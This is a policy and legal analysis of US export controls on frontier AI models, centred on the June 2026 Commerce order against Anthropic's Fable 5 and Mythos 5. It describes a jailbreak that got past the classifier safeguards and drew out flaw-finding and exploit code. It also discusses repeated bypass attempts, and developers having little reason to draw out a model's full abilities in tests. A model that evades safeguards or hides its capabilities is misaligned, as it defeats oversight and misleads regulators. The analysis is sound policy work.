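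What a model can do also depends on how much computing power its user devotes to running it. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they can often solve harder problems when they reason for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 1 trillion active parameters that reasons for a million tokens uses 2 × 10^18 operations, a fifty-millionth of the training threshold. A wealthy buyer could pay for thousands of such runs, or have many copies work as a team. A figure that the developer fixed when training ended would not reflect this additional computing.

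China's draft partly addresses this with a separate entry for agents. According to 荣, it would restrict technology that lets an agent break a job into at least 20 linked steps, coordinates at least 60 agents at once, or works with at least 200 outside tools, provided that it also meets set accuracy rates. These tests are closer to what an attacker would want, but the results still depend on the tasks used. An agent that correctly plans 90% of holiday bookings may fail at most network intrusions.

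A compute threshold can also cover harmless models. A company might spend 10^26 operations on a model that makes video for advertisements and cannot write code. As developers find better data and methods, they need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models each year. Raising the threshold to exempt harmless models would exempt more dangerous ones too.

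### What a capability-based definition would need

The alternative is to control models based on their demonstrated capabilities. To cover models that can take over a defended company network, for example, a government would have to describe the network and its defences and set the test conditions: whether the safeguards are on, what tools the model has, how much reasoning it can do and how many attempts it gets. For a control on weights, the safeguards should be off, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them. For a control on hosted access, it makes more sense to test the product as customers receive it and to include attempts to jailbreak it.

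The pass mark has to allow for chance. If the rule covers any model that succeeds in at least 5 of 20 attempts, a model with a long-run success rate of 35% is well above the mark but still has about a 12% chance of scoring 4 or fewer and escaping control. With 100 attempts and a mark of 25, that chance falls to about 1%. The mark may also be too high. A model that succeeds one time in five is below it, but an attacker using that model has an 89% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

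Besides a high score, the definition needs a comparison with open-weight models, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule but limited to the dangerous skill. The government would have to repeat that comparison whenever someone published a stronger open model. It would also have to decide when the developer must test again, because each round of post-training or new set of tools can change the score.

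The result may also depend on who runs the test. A developer that wants to avoid a licence has little reason to draw out its model's full abilities. An outside tester has no interest in a low score, but needs access before release and staff who are good at this work. Publishing the exact tasks would let developers train models to fail them, but keeping them secret would leave exporters unsure whether they were breaking the law. A binding result from an official tester would solve this, because exporters would know where they stood without seeing the tasks. BIS already classifies goods in a similar way, though a hard hacking test with many attempts could take longer.

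A drafter could combine the two approaches, using compute to decide which models need a test and the test to decide which need a licence. Most developers would then have no tests to run, and the video model would pass its test and need no licence. The small distilled model would still escape control, because it uses too little compute to trigger a test. A second trigger, for any model trained on a controlled model's answers, would formally cover it, but would rely on companies that had secretly copied a rival to report themselves.

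## Finding the legal authority for a control on exports or access

A government may lack the legal power to impose a control it wants. BIS can require a licence only for transactions that ECRA and the EAR cover. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law because the order covered the mere use of a model.

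An export lawyer would test such an order with four questions:

1. Is the model an item subject to the EAR?
2. Does the developer export it, reexport it or transfer it within a foreign country?
3. If the user is a foreign person in the United States, does the developer release technology or source code to that user?
4. Which provision requires a licence for the transaction?

### Whether a model is an item

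In the EAR, an item is a commodity, software or technology. Weights on a server in Ohio probably fall under the EAR, since they are in the United States and their developer has not published them. But the June letter named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology also has to be necessary for some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters can't have been referring to chatbots.

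Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software, because the public already had wide access. That would undercut the better argument that customers receive only the model's answers, never the model itself. If they never receive the model, Anthropic has not published it to them either.

### Three transactions

Three examples illustrate the other questions. An Indian engineer on a work visa handles a model's weights in San Francisco. A translator in Toronto sends a prompt to the same model, which runs on a server in Ohio. An engineer in Shenzhen asks the model how to apply a heat-resistant coating to turbine blades, and the answer includes unpublished details of a process on the control list.

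Nothing crosses a border in San Francisco, so the government would have to show a deemed export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. There is some doubt because a person who opens the file sees billions of numbers and learns almost nothing by reading them, and because computers run the file like object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out. But BIS classed weights as technology in entry 4E091, and someone who can copy the file can leave with a working model. Even so, the engineer's employer would need a licence for an unlisted item only if BIS had sent it a letter or some other rule on end use or end users applied.

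In the translator's case, the model's weights stay in Ohio and only a reply goes to Toronto. To require a licence, the government has to treat using the model as equivalent to receiving it. If the translator moved to Ohio without becoming a permanent resident, the reply would stay in the country too, and the government would have to classify the use as a release.

The answer about turbine blades is an export under the ordinary rules because it carries listed technology from the United States to China. But the developer may not know that it has exported anything, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew. If every detail came from a public textbook, the exclusion for published information would apply.

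| | Engineer with the weights | Translator sending a prompt | Answer with listed technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item subject to the EAR? | Yes, the weights | Yes, but the model stays in Ohio | Yes, unless the information is already public |
| Export or release? | Probably a release | Disputed | Export |
| What requires the licence? | A letter, or a list entry if BIS enforces one | A letter | The existing list entry for that technology |

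### The case against treating hosted access as an export

Nearly all of a hosted model's foreign users are in the translator's position, and BIS for years told companies that such use was not an export. In January 2009, it concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about the rules, that the EAR do not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how BIS applied the same view to software. Foreign users could work with a program on an American server without an export taking place, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown adds an opinion from 2011 and notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website after the June letter.

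BIS can change its advisory opinions, and it wrote these with rented computers and ordinary business software in mind. But companies across the industry relied on the opinions. The letter seems to assume that BIS has the wider power without explaining why the earlier view was wrong.

A rule that BIS issued in 2016 is harder for the government to get around, because it deals with the meaning of "release". BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because neither necessarily reveals the underlying technology. The test under the rule is what the foreign person gets to see. A person who uses Fable 5 all day actually sees its answers, but those answers don't show its weights, architecture or source code.

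Harvard Law Review also draws an analogy with object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of reconstructing a model from its answers should not make access to those answers a deemed export. The analogy helps the translator only after the move to Ohio, because sending object code abroad is an export. For a user in Toronto, the objection has to be the simpler one that Anthropic has not sent the model anywhere.

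### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill that would give BIS the missing power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) gives the definition, which has three main parts:

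- A foreign person gets access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The commerce secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

That would cover the translator in Toronto, and apparently in Ohio too, since the text does not require the user to be abroad. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the bill, told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition the House passed does not list any countries.

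Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that current law does not cover access. The bill's sponsor, Representative Lawler, said that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover it, so the government can still argue that it does so implicitly. Courts also give little weight to what one Congress thinks an earlier one meant. In the debate, members spoke mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, although Baumgartner also mentioned tools for offensive cyber operations. The bill is therefore better evidence of how people in Washington understood the law in January than of what ECRA means.

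The Remote Access Security Act has stalled in the Senate. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still showed it with the Banking Committee in August 2026. The committee has also had a companion bill, S. 3519, since December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The case for treating it as an export

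Commerce has not published a legal defence of its position, but its second letter to Anthropic, on 26 June, gives some idea of its reasoning. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the passage lifting the licence requirement for certain organisations and their foreign employees, "including deemed exports and reexports". Commerce would not have needed to mention deemed exports unless it thought that a foreign employee in the United States received controlled technology by using the model.

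One way to defend that view is to point to distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by asking it many questions. If a rival can do this, the government can argue that access gradually gives away the technology. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies copy models this way.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it applies only to customers who ask a great many questions, but the order also covered someone who asked one. Second, distillation can copy a model's abilities without revealing how its developer built it. The copy has its own weights and perhaps a different architecture, so even a rival that succeeds may never learn the information that the EAR define as technology. A government might reasonably care more about the abilities than the information, but it would then need a law that controls abilities.

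Rozenshtein's argument starts from a model's answers. BIS controls some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer with the information necessary to build such software could itself be technology. Sending that answer to a foreign customer would clearly be a release or an export, as with the turbine blades.

This works well for some answers. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run commands. But the entry exempts information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident. So a working attack program that the model wrote for a stranger might need a licence, while a similar answer to a company repairing its own product might not.

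The argument based on a model's answers works less well for a ban on all foreign use. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and the June letter neither mentioned answers nor said which controlled items they might help to make. Harvard Law Review adds that future answers do not exist yet, so access to them is only potential. Rozenshtein acknowledges that to justify a blanket ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

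Under current law, the government has a good case for controlling particular answers but a weak one for controlling every prompt from a foreign person.

### How BIS controlled remote access to chips

In November 2026, BIS issued a general rule on remote access, which it says is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires a licence to ship the chips if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS did not adopt the theory of the June letter, nor did it declare, as it could have, that renting a chip over the internet is an export of the chip.

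Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, so its owner may need a licence for chips it has had for years. According to the Wiley alert, the rule narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it.

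A similar rule for models could require a licence to install weights on a foreign server, and make the licence conditional on the operator screening its users. BIS would be regulating the copying of a file to another country, which is clearly an export. The rule would not affect the translator in Toronto as long as the weights and the chips stay in Ohio.

### The two grounds in the June letter

Even if access is an export, some provision has to require a licence for it. The letter cited two.

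Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA directs Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as telling a person that an export needs a licence. The section therefore supports imposing a control by letter, and it has no list of countries that would stop a control from applying worldwide.

However, it covers technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments, and ECRA requires that process to include a period for public comment. In 2018, BIS asked for comments on a long list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. Commerce could point to that request, but "AI" is a field of research, and a company could not have learned from the 2018 notice which models the government had in mind. When the letter was sent, BIS was also preparing a published rule under the same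 section. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that the rule reached the White House for review on 4 June, eight days before the letter. The announcement gave the rule's title, "Critical Technologies Controls", but not its text.

The other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS does not need a list entry.

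The letter applied the licence requirement to everyone who was not American, including ordinary users in Portugal and Anthropic's own Canadian staff. The best argument for such a broad requirement is that access is easy to pass on. A Chinese intelligence unit could use an account in Portugal, so a control that covered only China would fail. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require licences worldwide.

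When BIS worried in November that chips were being diverted, it named five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) and exempted most shipments there to American-owned companies. The June letter contained no such finding about Portugal or Canada and didn't identify the feared military-intelligence use. If a general possibility of diversion were enough, the list of countries in section 744.22 would have no effect.

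Commerce could reply that section 4817 supplies the worldwide scope and section 744.22 provides an additional reason. But both provisions control exports, reexports and transfers, so neither helps Commerce if using a hosted model is none of these.

### Other legal routes

A published list entry would have told every developer which models needed a licence and for which countries. Harvard Law Review treats this option as unavailable from May 2025, when BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. But on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was a "rule" that could not take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect, so Commerce could perhaps have announced that it would enforce entry 4E091. But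 this would have given Commerce control of the model weights, which Anthropic was not sending to customers.

Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. BIS can add an entry quickly, and the entry expires after a year unless BIS extends or replaces it. In January 2020, BIS used the series for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. This kind of entry would suit an AI model with a new and alarming ability. But like a permanent entry, it controls only the export of an item, and BIS can't use it to treat access as an export.

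Emergency economic powers suit restrictions on access to hosted models better than export control law does, because the government would not have to show that a model had moved. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, covers transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

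A control under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would also require the president to first declare an emergency over a threat from abroad. An existing declaration, Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries and communications technology, but it was designed to keep foreign products out of the United States rather than to restrict exports of American ones.

Congress also limited these powers through the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using them to block trade in "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this limit when they stopped Commerce from restricting the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A model's answers look like information, and many resemble articles or computer manuals. The government could reply that a model writes each answer on request, and that the Treasury has long read the amendment as covering only material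 that already exists at the time of the transaction. No court appears to have settled whether the amendment covers a model's answers.

### Speed, secrecy and the missing standard

ECRA gives BIS unusual freedom over procedure. Section 4821(a) lets it issue rules without the usual draft and comment period. BIS often relies on this, as it did in November 2026, when *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) further delayed its rules on companies owned by listed parties. A letter to a single company probably avoids review by Congress as well, because the law that requires agencies to submit rules to Congress excludes rules that apply only to particular parties.

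There are good reasons to want an instrument like this. Hoefer points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that a government cannot undo an export once a capability has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Advance notice of a ban would give a rival weeks to query the model for distillation. Attackers could also learn from a public explanation which jailbreak to try.

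BIS can also publish a rule that binds companies the same day, so speed is a weaker reason to use a letter than it seems. A rule does take longer to draft and clear with other departments, perhaps by weeks. The more important difference is that a letter can be kept secret, but in June Anthropic announced the order at once, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A government can hide a letter about one shipment of machine parts, but people will notice when a letter shuts off a service they use every day, although the government can still keep its evidence confidential.

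Because of the secrecy, other developers could not tell what would bring them a similar letter. Hoefer describes two tests that the government might have been applying. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other models. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. If that was true, there was no reason for a control under the first test, but under the second there was a reason to control Fable 5 and probably several of its competitors. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release, but there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

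Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS usually aims its letters at dealings with particular buyers and often follows them with a public rule. A drafter could require that follow-up by having a letter lapse after 60 days unless BIS published the test behind it, with the details of any vulnerability in a confidential annex. BIS could still act overnight, but other companies would learn the standard within two months. Rozenshtein would go further and have Congress set the standards and the process for controlling advanced models.

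### Challenging an order in court

A company that challenges a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act and argues that the decision was arbitrary or went against the evidence. ECRA exempts export control decisions from that act's provisions on judicial review and rulemaking. A judge can still hear a claim that an order violates the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech, or that the agency had no power to issue the order.

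The second kind of claim is difficult to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. Showing that Commerce read the word "export" too broadly may not meet that standard.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government over that month's order. Legion is based in the United States but has software developers in Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential". It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that Legion also wanted its access back while the case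 continued.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion's claims include that the order exceeds both ECRA and IEEPA, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also invokes the Berman Amendment, arguing that the model is informational material. It may do so because the amendment is the kind of specific prohibition that the Supreme Court requires. But the amendment limits the president's emergency powers, and Commerce's letter relied on ECRA.

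The government could also dispute who caused the harm. The order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Legion's American staff. They lost access because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it shut out everyone. Legion would answer that this was a predictable result of the order, and that the order itself barred its Canadian developers.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It may never decide whether access is an export, because a judge can dismiss a case as moot once the plaintiff has regained access and no live dispute remains.

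Two rulings in a different dispute give some indication of how judges treat security measures against an AI company. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In August, a federal judge in California held that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and had no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model. In September, a divided federal appeals court in Washington held in a separate and narrower case that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

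Neither case involved export law. But Legion sued in Washington, where the trial court has to follow the appeals court's precedents and at least two appeals judges have accepted the government's security reasons for restricting the same company.

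## Carrying out an access control: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic shut off both models within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, without waiting for a court to decide whether hosted access is an export. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

| Dates in 2026 | Licence required for | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Nobody | General public | A small group of partners |
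| 12 to 26 June | Every foreign person and every destination abroad | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | The same, except for Mythos 5 at named organisations | None | More than 100 US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 30 June | Nobody | General public, from 1 July | US organisations first, others after talks with the government |

### From release to order

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest hacking models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. When a classifier blocked a request, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead.

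Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government and others tested these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials knew of the release and did not object.

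Officials already had doubts about Anthropic because of Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut it off when the government asked. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over this case, while a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had acted without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

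On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned during a White House call about something else that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

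The government began with a request on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's side says that in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. The models were still online when the deadline passed. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

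### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export of either model. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

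Under that wording, access depended on both a user's location and their citizenship or immigration status. If using a hosted model is an export, as Commerce assumed, an American citizen using Fable 5 in Paris needed a licence, as did a French citizen using it in Chicago. Anthropic could serve only US citizens, permanent residents and protected persons who were inside the United States. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available to everyone.

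Lutnick gave no evidence for the military-intelligence risk cited in the letter, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but it was less clear how Anthropic could get the licence requirement lifted. On 18 June, four members of the House were still asking Lutnick for the criteria for lifting it, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026).

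Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so it could not realistically have kept the consumer product running by applying for licences.

### Why an order about foreign persons shut out everyone

Anthropic's explanation was that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes nationality. A Brazilian student in Boston, for example, has an American internet address and may well have an American bank card.

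A proper check would have had several parts:

- **Location.** Anthropic would have had to confirm that the user was in the United States and detect people using software that disguises where they are.
- **Legal status.** A US passport proves citizenship, but an ordinary driving licence generally does not. An Indian passport does not prove that its holder is a foreign person either, because the holder may also have a green card.
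- **The person at the keyboard.** Colleagues and families share accounts, so one check at registration is not enough.
- **Business customers.** An American company that uses the model has foreign employees, and may build the model into a product for its own customers. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls of their own to establish users' nationality.

At this scale, even a check with a small error rate would admit many foreign persons. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million people in the United States ask for access and 5% of them are foreign persons. A check that catches 99% of those 2.5 million people still admits 25,000. If each of them accounted for one violation, the company could face about $9.4 billion in penalties at BIS's civil maximum of $374,474 per violation. BIS would be unlikely to seek a penalty near that size from a company that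 had tried hard to comply, but a cautious lawyer would still advise shutting everything down first.

The check would have taken weeks rather than hours. If 2% of the 50 million applicants had sent documents that software could not read, and a reviewer had spent five minutes on each, the reviews would have taken about 83,000 hours, or two weeks for 1,000 reviewers. Anthropic would also have had to hire and train the reviewers and securely store copies of millions of identity documents.

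Earlier in June, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it request an image of a government identity document in some circumstances. PixelMind AI presented the change as a direct response to the order and said users could regain access by proving US citizenship, but permanent residents were also eligible. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* treated the change mainly as age verification that probably would not restore access to the model. The clause took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 had returned.

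Anthropic's explanation accounts for the first night better than for the next two weeks, when the company could perhaps have reopened Fable 5 to American companies willing to certify which of their staff were US persons. One likely reason not to try is that the talks might have made such a system unnecessary within days. Another is that many companies would have refused to sort their employees by nationality for one AI model.

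### Foreign employees

Unlike a website, an American employer has to check that each new employee may work in the country, so Anthropic could identify most of its foreign staff from its own records. The order applied to them from the first evening. Axios reported that it immediately affected the company, where many foreign-born workers need the models for their jobs. The order did not cover those who had become US citizens or permanent residents.

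The staff restriction had the best legal basis of any part of the order where it applied to staff who handle the weights, but it fit the stated danger poorly. A foreign engineer at Anthropic did not need a jailbreak to access abilities the company had built and was testing, and Lutnick did not publicly accuse any employee.

Foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but the exemption did not mention Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Read literally, it meant that for four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5.

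### Two accounts of the danger

The government argued that only Fable 5's safeguards separated a consumer product from a cyber weapon, and that someone had bypassed them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made this case publicly on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". To support the government's case, Sacks also cited Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

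Officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as much as about the flaw. One told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. These accounts may differ partly because the two sides meant different things by "fix". Anthropic believed that no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks, while officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass.

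Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws, which the company said on 12 June were minor and previously known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same things. Three less capable models (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are right, an attacker could still use other models to do everything described in Amazon's report after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

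Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. The company had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter against the restrictions, and The Decoder later counted over 100.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. It also tested what Amazon's researchers had found, which may be less than a skilled attacker could find with the same technique. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. That would justify serious concern, but the government has not published evidence for it.

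The government may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Semafor, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. A leak to China would fit the letter's military-intelligence reason much better than a jailbreak does, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can.

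### The exemption of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, 15 June. The talks had stalled by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan. The talks then resumed, and Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, took a leading part. Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced friction (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

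On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Glasswing before the order, and the foreign firms in that group still had to wait for access.

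The annex made the order workable by basing access on a user's organisation instead of their nationality. For example, Anthropic only had to check that an account belonged to a bank listed in the annex, and the bank did not have to exclude its Canadian engineers. This method suits a specialised tool with a few hundred customers, but it could not have restored access to Fable 5, because most of its users were people and companies that no official had assessed.

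Commerce released Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, first. Its protection came from knowing the recipients, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was irrelevant to it. Fable 5 had unknown users and depended on its safeguards, which were still in dispute.

Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. A hospital or power company on the list could not be sure of still having access to the model the following week.

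### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic trained an additional classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. An attacker can also try that technique more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after ten attempts and about 63% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, and a long run of blocked requests gives the company a chance to notice the account.

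The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every thousand, 10,000 more requests a day would go to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so an attacker whose request is correctly blocked may still get a similar answer.

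Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the order. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is the only public report of their view. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that officials had told the testing body earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

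Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on other companies' cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Although Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving the model to more partners at home and abroad, so officials kept a say over who received it.

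### How an export control produced conduct commitments

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives three commitments:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

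In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test both. It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also offered dedicated research teams and a large amount of computing power, and said it would work towards a voluntary standard for the industry.

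Lutnick had restricted who could receive two models. He lifted the restriction in return for promises about how Anthropic would test, secure and report on its models, including ones it had not yet built. These promises are all conduct rules, and they apply whether a model's users are American or foreign.

The order gave Commerce this bargaining power because it blocked far more use than Commerce had reason to fear. Officials had no objection to a student in Lisbon using Fable 5 for homework, but Anthropic lost that student's business and everyone else's while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. There was no published test for lifting the order, so the company's quickest way to end it was to satisfy the officials who had imposed it.

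BIS often attaches conditions to exports, as it did for H200 chips. The H200 conditions are in a published rule that applies to every exporter, whereas Anthropic negotiated its conditions in private. Five senators objected to this in a letter of 3 August published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They asked what legal authority the government has to require changes to a model when the alternative is an export control, and how it records such changes.

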